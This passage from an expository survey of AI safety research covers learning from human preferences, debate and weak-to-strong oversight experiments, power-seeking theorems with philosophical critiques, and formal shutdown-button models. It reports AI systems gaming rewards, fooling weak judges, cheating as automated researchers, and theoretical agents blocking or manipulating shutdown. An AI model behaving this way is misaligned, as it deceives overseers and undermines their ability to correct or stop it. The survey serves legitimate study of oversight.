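To fit the choices, the researchers needed a rule connecting rewards to preferences. Write R(A) for the total reward that the model predicts over clip A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

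P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 1, the model gives A an 88% chance of being picked. This probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so it is about 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.1 if they pick B. A surprising choice changes the model much more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes.

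On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent did better than the ordinary algorithm at the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

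The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A backflip is hard to describe in a formula, and a person can't easily demonstrate one with a body like the robot's, but most people can recognise one. The method lets people train a system to do things they can't do themselves, as long as they can judge the result. People had to keep judging throughout training. In an early case of an agent gaming a learned reward, one agent trained only on comparisons collected at the start learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever.

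### From backflips to chat models

The same method made language models much easier to use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model on such comparisons with essentially the same formula as in 2017. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation.

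People preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The models still gave some odd answers. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling the contractors to reward humility.

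The restated problem was a great success as machine learning. By late 2023 the method was a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. Safety researchers did not invent it. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier papers on learning from human ratings and follow the basic approach of two of them. They scaled it up, and said that they were motivated in part by wanting to communicate complex goals to AI systems.

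Training on human feedback was less successful as an answer to the original worry about controlling a superintelligence. Ouyang and colleagues had a much more modest aim. They called a model aligned if it followed its users' intentions and was helpful, honest and harmless. Citing Bostrom, they acknowledged that they were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Like Amodei in 2016, they defended working on current systems because it showed them what works. But a contractor who compares two answers can reward only the one that looks better. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, its overseers may be unable to tell which version is safe to run.

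### Judges who can't check the answer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that AI systems could help by exposing each other's mistakes. Two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that said the most useful true things. For example, if one recommends a holiday in Bali, the other may point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first may reply that there is an express service. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

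In mathematics, debate can let a judge catch an error in a calculation too long for the judge to do. Suppose one debater says there are 173 primes between 1 and 1,024, when there are 172. The debater must then say how many are in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts will be wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half again, and after ten splits only one number is left. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered this only as an analogy, because human judges have biases and debaters may not play perfectly. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten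 digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

Other proposals build up the judge's abilities in stages. In iterated amplification, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a close relative of debate, researchers automate human judgement and then amplify it. In recursive reward modelling, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), models that have learned human preferences give feedback to other models, and each generation of reward models helps train more capable systems. The simplest way for a model to help is to write criticisms for a human judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.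 Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether the critic or the model being criticised gains the advantage as models improve.

Researchers needed a way to test such methods before superhuman systems existed. Ajeya Cotra suggested "sandwiching", in which a model knows more than the people supervising it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports a simplified version in which people chatted with an unreliable assistant while answering multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about long stories that participants had only five minutes to read.

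| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The people and the model did better together than either did alone, which was encouraging. But Bowman and colleagues counted only four people's results for each task. They excluded the best of the five participants, who knew or read too much to stand in for a non-expert. The participants also learned the right answer after each question, which nobody could tell them in the situation the experiment was meant to imitate. They were often too confident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question reached 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

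Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed the people altogether. At OpenAI, they had a small model label examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. If the large model merely imitated its supervisor, it would be no better. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

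where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. A student that scores 70% with a 60% supervisor and an 80% ceiling has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% when training also reinforced its own confident answers. On chess puzzles, the recovered share fell as the student grew, and it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the task most like real supervision. Adding labels doesn't always help, because a student trained on enough of its supervisor's mistakes can learn to copy them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding labels eventually eliminated the benefit.

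Burns and colleagues also explained why their experiment might be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a vast amount of human writing, including examples of people doing such tasks well, so the weak labels only had to bring out abilities it already had. A superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A human supervisor's errors may also be easier for it to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

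### Does supervision keep pace?

Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight fares as the gap in ability widens. They gave AI systems chess-style ratings and studied four contests between overseers and overseen systems, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) reports that even chains of overseers, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones step by step, succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. Debate did best, according to Elasky and colleagues, but success rates fell in all four contests as the overseen system grew stronger. In chess, a 400-point lead means the stronger player can expect to win about ten points out of eleven. Bostrom's superintelligence would be much further ahead of its overseers than that.

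Experiments with human judges give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people made judgments about little-known science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, didn't help. The final score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but the researchers had deliberately arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief, so the improvement is more impressive than the score. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

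AI judges matter more in practice, because people can't read everything that models produce. Debate did not help them consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Tests by Elasky and colleagues on code and logic puzzles partly explain this. A critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise what it said without checking it. The three successful pairs were the most capable, which gives some hope for stronger systems, but a judge can check an objection only if it understands it. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the results.

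These experiments left the debaters as they were. Training them to win is a harder test, because training rewards any trick that fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to get wrong ones accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this:

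| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between a weak judge and a perfect one. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on instead of declining. Judges weaker than this one were fooled sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for it. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right.

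*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. That description is too harsh after these experiments, though it is fair for large-scale work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production. Learning from human preferences spread through the industry because it improved products immediately, but the methods meant for judges who can't check the answer are still mostly research projects.

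These methods are also hard to test, even with more funding, because researchers need to know the right answers to tell whether supervision worked. They therefore choose tasks that people or computers can already check. Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody would need a weak judge for such tasks, since the correct answers make a better reward. Success on these tasks is evidence about tasks without known answers, but whether the results carry over remains untested. Most of these experiments also don't include a model that tries to mislead its supervisor in pursuit of its own goals. Kenton and colleagues did instruct their model to misbehave and found that training overrode the instruction, but an instruction is probably easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

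Anthropic has since used AI models to research weak-to-strong generalization. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, costing about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that one of the leading methods was also tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, where the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

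The AI researchers also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to assess and read off the results. The human researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. Anthropic says that people can still work out what the AI researchers did and why, but warns that later models may produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

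## Theorems on power-seeking

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any goal. In the original argument about AI risk, it gave capable machines a general reason to escape supervision, and so gave people a reason to supervise them more closely. In 2020 the thesis still rested mainly on thought experiments such as Omohundro's chess robot, and critics such as Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker thought it projected human instincts onto machines.

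Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the thesis into a theorem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had earlier proved a result about agents that allocate resources among the regions of a simplified environment, but presented it at a workshop. The 2021 paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and used Markov decision processes, the field's own model of an agent. Turner and colleagues also responded directly to LeCun's and Pinker's criticism, arguing that the tendency to seek power comes from symmetries in the agent's environment and doesn't require human-like instincts.

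### Measuring power

A Markov decision process normally includes a reward function. Turner and colleagues left it out so they could study what optimal policies have in common across many reward functions.

Their basic tool is the visit distribution, which lists how often an agent following a given policy will visit each state. A visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ, where γ is the discount rate. At γ = 0.5, an agent that stays in one state forever has an entry of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, for that state and 0 for every other. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. The visit distributions available from a state therefore describe everything an agent there can do, whatever its goal.

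Some philosophers define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and Turner and colleagues turned this into a formula. Write R(s) for the reward in state s, and V*(s) for the highest expected total reward an agent can get from s. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over many reward functions R, of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

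In the paper's small example, an agent stands at a junction. It can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room, and it can't return to the junction. Each room has two spots. In the right room the agent can stay in either spot, but in the left room it can stay only in the lower one, because the upper one always sends it back. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Where the agent is | What it can do | POWER | At γ = 0.5 |
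|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay there forever | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left room, lower spot | Stay, or alternate between the two spots | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.61 |
| Right room | Stay in whichever spot is better | 2/3 | 0.67 |

A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. In the right room, the agent gets the larger number at every step. In the left room, it can choose the better spot on odd-numbered steps but is always in the lower spot on even-numbered steps. At γ = 0.5, the odd-numbered steps carry two-thirds of the weight, so POWER there is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.61.

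Shutdown scores 1/2 rather than zero because, in the model, shutdown is a state like any other, with a reward that the agent collects forever. Under some reward functions, it is the best state for the agent to be in.

### What "most" means

A state's POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all reward only being shut down, then shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on this choice, so they compared each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. They say an inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations satisfy the inequality as reverse it, not counting ties.

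The theorem also needs a symmetry. The options on the right must contain a copy of the options on the left, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every visit distribution on the left into one on the right. In the example, each spot in the left room swaps with a spot in the right room. The agent must also be able to reach each room only through its own door. The theorem then states that going right is optimal for most reward functions, at any discount rate. The proof is short:

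1. Take a reward function under which going left is strictly better. Call the best total on the left L and the best total on the right M, so L is greater than M.
2. Swap the rewards of each state on the left and its partner on the right.
3. The best route on the left now has a copy on the right worth L. Each route on the left is now worth what its copy on the right was worth before, which is at most M. Going right is therefore better.
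4. Repeating the swap restores the original, so two different reward functions can't turn into the same one. Every permutation that favours going left has its own partner that favours going right, and left can never have a majority.

This result is weaker than "most" suggests, because "at least as many" allows an even split. If the right also has a useful option with no counterpart on the left, as it does here, the theorem implies that right wins outright for at least some starting reward functions, but it does not give the margin.

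Exact copies are rare outside small examples. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a second result for agents that maximise only their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. For these agents, only where they end up matters. Shutdown is a single state that they can't leave, so if they could end up in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that walks into a ghost reaches one "game over" state, but an agent that avoids the ghost can reach thousands of outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

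However, optimal agents don't always seek POWER. In one of the paper's examples, a state with a POWER of 3/4 leads to three endings, and a state with a POWER of 2/3 leads to two of the same three. With uniformly random rewards, heading for the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time, because the best ending is usually one of the two that the agent can reach more quickly through the other state.

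### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents rarely find the best policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel published at NeurIPS in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a broader condition. They considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting the setting can turn every decision for A into a decision for B.

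Suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying, eating a cherry or eating an apple, and values these at 10, 5 and 0. He will choose to die. If the value of death is swapped with that of the cherry or the apple, he will choose that fruit instead. Of the six permutations of the values, two lead him to die and four lead him to survive. In general, if n different permutations each turn every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The 2021 theorem gave no such figure.

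Even a procedure that ignores its setting and picks an ending at random meets the condition and counts as retargetable, though one that always chooses death does not. The random procedure survives two-thirds of the time but isn't designed to pursue power, so "tends to seek power" here means only that more of the available outcomes require staying alive.

Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any screen and chose among them by reward would leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, couldn't find its way out, so changing its rewards made no difference. If a better explorer stays in the first room because it values a key there above a sword elsewhere, swapping the two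 values sends it after the sword. Turner and Tadepalli inferred that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to train agents that seek power in the real world. On this view, present agents are safe partly because they aren't capable enough to seek power.

Another difficulty, which their analysis of the game reveals, is that the prediction depends on whether the theorist assigns rewards to moves or to final outcomes, and the theorem doesn't specify which to use. Suppose that only one of the player's five possible first moves, climbing down the ladder, avoids death. A procedure that assigns rewards to moves will usually choose one of the other four and die, while one that assigns rewards to outcomes will usually climb down and live. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over moves is less worrying but also less useful, which is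 reasonable, since people want machines that achieve results.

### Goals that training leaves open

Neither paper covers how training selects an agent's goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) partly addresses this. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

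Rewards for states that never came up in training can take any value without changing how the agent behaved in training, so Krakovna and Kramar permuted only those rewards. They imagined an agent that enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down gives 10 points once, and another state gives 1 point per visit. If the agent can return to that state often enough that its discounted visits add up to 4, going there is worth 4 points, so the agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 point and the other state worth 40, so the agent prefers to carry on. If there are n such states to swap with, at least n out of every n + 1 permuted goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine such states.

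| Paper | What makes the decision | Which goals count |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The best policy for a reward function | All permutations |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | All permutations that the procedure allows |
| Krakovna and Kramar | The best policy for a learned goal | Only permutations that fit the agent's behaviour in training |

The 90% is a share of goals. It is a probability only if training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions. Real training favors some goals over others, because a neural network that has learned to treat similar things similarly won't attach arbitrary values to everything it hasn't seen. Krakovna and Kramar also make two assumptions that favor their result. They assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in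 training, and that it collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the 2021 model it collects that reward forever.

### From shutdown to takeover

None of these models includes a person. In a Markov decision process, an agent avoids a shutdown state just as it would avoid a hole in the floor. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't yet formally understand when seeking POWER means disempowering others. They conjectured that agents with γ close to 1 would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but cautioned that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

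Turner was less cautious in the introduction to his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. There he cites the theorems in support of instrumental convergence, then predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also puts the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, though he doesn't claim to derive that figure from the mathematics. So Turner, and not just careless readers, took the theorems to show more than they prove.

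In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examined the gap between the power-seeking theorems and the conclusion that AI would take over. He pointed out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for existential risk therefore has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and not just that power is useful. Thorstad calls this claim about agents Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

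His first objection to the 2021 paper is premise shifting. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, but the claim that needs proof is that machines will try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown only explains why people can't stop a machine that is already trying to do that. Power in the paper's sense also just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so a machine that wants to save the whales would seek it too. And disempowering people doesn't always preserve options, since it leaves the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

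The objection succeeds against the inference from resisting shutdown to taking over. It is less fair as a criticism of the theorems' role in the original argument, where resistance to shutdown matters even if the machine has no goal of acting against humanity, because someone who can't switch off a machine with a slightly wrong goal has already lost control of it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is a counterexample. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem's reasoning most reward functions favour going there.

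The same trick works on Pac-Man. If the game had 98 differently coloured "game over" screens and counted each as a separate outcome, death would be the best choice under 98% of permutations, even though the only change would be dividing death into more outcomes.

Defenders of the theorem could accept the result, but then building a Dreamland and telling the machine about it would be an easy remedy for the danger. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see no important difference between one sheep and another, and would value all of Dreamland about as much as shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, and it is surely right. But it relies on knowledge of what agents are likely to care about. The theorem uses no such knowledge, and without it the theorem's counts can't serve as probabilities.

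The third objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, not on the values it would have after a swap. Defenders might reply that a machine with safe values is lucky, because it could easily have had different ones. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Three-quarters of the permutations of his values favour one of the crimes. It doesn't follow that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't raise that chance.

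This objection applies only partly to Krakovna and Kramar, because they don't permute anything that training has settled. If training included old ladies, the agent's attitude towards them stays fixed. But Krakovna and Kramar still treat every remaining permutation as equally likely, and Thorstad's point applies fully to that assumption.

Thorstad is less convincing about how well real systems learn values. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not and gave good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it will do. METR caught models cheating on coding tasks even though they could explain that users didn't want them to cheat. Such cheating gives little support to the theorems' main prediction, though, since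 researchers saw no self-preservation even in a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to seek reward.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow granted the assumption that Thorstad attacked. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires, and used standard decision theory to work out what she would probably do. He found that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that keep her desires unchanged, and choices that give her more options later. He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, the other items on Bostrom's list.

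Part of Gallow's explanation is the difference between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he might fail. A machine that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first. Someone could object that a superintelligence would be able to acquire resources at little cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this objection assumes knowledge of the machine's desires, which the argument was supposed to do without.

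Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question even what Gallow conceded. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, that would remove the second bias.

However, comparing plans one at a time can hide a tendency. If most good plans for most goals begin with raising money, a machine with random desires will probably raise money, even if no single plan that starts this way is more likely to be best than a single plan that doesn't. Gallow told critics of an early draft that the assumption to challenge was his probability distribution over desires, and asked what distribution they would use instead. He also had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision. That is a serious limitation, because seeking power often opens up later choices while leaving more to chance.

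In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answered Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a more general defence. He replaced the reward sums of reinforcement learning with decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. One position is more powerful than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes.

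Tarsney made "wider" precise in four ways. In the simplest, the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, plus others. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the stronger position. If the stronger position extends the range in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach it, if the risk is small enough. The other two versions permute the outcomes before comparing positions, as Turner and colleagues did, and give weaker results.

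His defence meets some of the objections. It doesn't assume a particular kind of environment or a discounted sum of rewards. It also addresses Gallow's distinction between having power and pursuing it, by showing that agents will sometimes give something up to gain power. The two versions without permutations avoid the Dreamland problem, since adding thousands of sheep to count doesn't give an agent the lotteries available outside Dreamland. But these versions rarely apply, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

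Tarsney's treatment of survival needs the further assumption that an agent which survives could, by doing nothing, bring about the same lottery as its death would, so survival can only add options. This assumption fails for an agent that cares whether it exists, because surviving and doing nothing is then a different outcome from dying.

Tarsney also proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals is likelier to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, because it is certain to avoid that outcome there and has only a 92% chance of avoiding it in the second.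 An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, because it has a 25% chance of getting that outcome there and only an 11% chance in the first. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of how the agent's desires are distributed.

That difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. If an agent can gain the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, no expected utility maximiser will rank any other position higher, and almost absolute power is almost as attractive. The theorems are therefore most informative about a machine with a good chance of taking over, which is the case the original argument was about. They are much less informative about machines that share the world with many rivals of similar strength, where seeking power carries risks and other serious drawbacks.

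Tarsney doesn't answer two of Thorstad's objections, as he more or less admits. He doesn't defend the assumption that real machines will have anything like random goals, and he doesn't say when gaining power means taking it from others. In his example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza without anyone having lost any.

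### Turner's second thoughts

Turner came to think that optimal policies were the wrong subject for the 2021 paper. In an online exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and would resemble a cheat sheet more than a skill, so studying such policies could mislead people about intelligence. Turner defended studying them as a simplified first step. Turner later added a note to the exchange conceding that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made the work far less influential.

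Turner later came to think that the 2021 paper also conflated the reward function used in training with the trained agent's goal. The 2022 paper distinguishes the two in a footnote. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with internal goals, such as one that chooses plans by how many diamonds they will produce. But the theorems don't show that reinforcement learning produces such agents, a question that was also open about Omohundro's planner in 2014.

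Turner thought the 2022 paper was better for explaining the danger to the wider machine learning community, because it had at least a chance of applying to realistic agents and training methods. The paper doesn't assume that agents are optimal, but its prediction about the real world depends on what Turner and Tadepalli openly call speculation, that highly capable agents may pursue internal goals and that different rewards would instil different ones. Turner hesitated to publicise even this paper, for fear of encouraging misguided ideas about machines that maximise utility. By September 2024, Turner was less pessimistic about the technical problem of alignment and expected most of the remaining danger to come from people misusing AI.

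## Theorems on shutdown

In the theorems on power-seeking, shutdown is just a state with low POWER, and the models include no person who could press an off switch. Other researchers added that person and treated resistance to shutdown as a design problem, asking what goals or beliefs would lead a machine to leave its off switch alone.

### Rewarding a machine for shutting down

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set out the problem formally. Its co-authors included Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they presented it at an AAAI workshop, six years after that society's panel had been so sceptical. The paper defined a corrigible agent as one that at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

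They then studied one small part of this, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its task if nobody presses the button, and earns a reward for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how large to make that reward.

Suppose the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 1 point to block the button or to trick the programmers into pressing it.

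| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Trick them into pressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

With too small a reward, the agent blocks the button. With too large a reward, it gets itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button it might do something harmful to make the programmers press it. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. (Some philosophers would accept the larger reward. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that an AI whose goal is to be shut down would simply push its own button if it escaped control, and that the danger of manipulation is not so serious.)

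A reward of exactly 10 works, but only until the agent's prospects change. If it wins a lottery and can now do much more for its task, it has a reason to block the button again. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a remedy, which he illustrated with an AI and a person holding a detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the shutdown reward includes a correction:

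f = (expected task score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown reward if somebody does).

The correction keeps the two cases equal in value, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. Unfortunately, it also won't give up anything to keep the button useful. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a trivial delay to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

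The correction also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score if nobody presses the button would rise to 10, and the correction would give it the same score when the arm does press the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever one failed.

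Soares and colleagues also objected to penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for methods that the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They did not prove that every formula must fail, and they stressed that the shutdown button was a toy model. But the model was faithful to the original argument, since its agent can know that its programmers meant something else and still resist correction.

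### Agents that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong moved the problem into reinforcement learning in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They wanted an agent that people could interrupt repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Roughly, they called an agent safely interruptible if it still learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

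In a simplified version of their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator stops the robot outside and carries it in. Interrupted trips earn nothing, so trips outside earn 0.5 points on average, and a robot that treats the interruptions as part of its task will learn to stay indoors.

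Whether the robot counts them depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each action, they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best action available in s′;
- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′.

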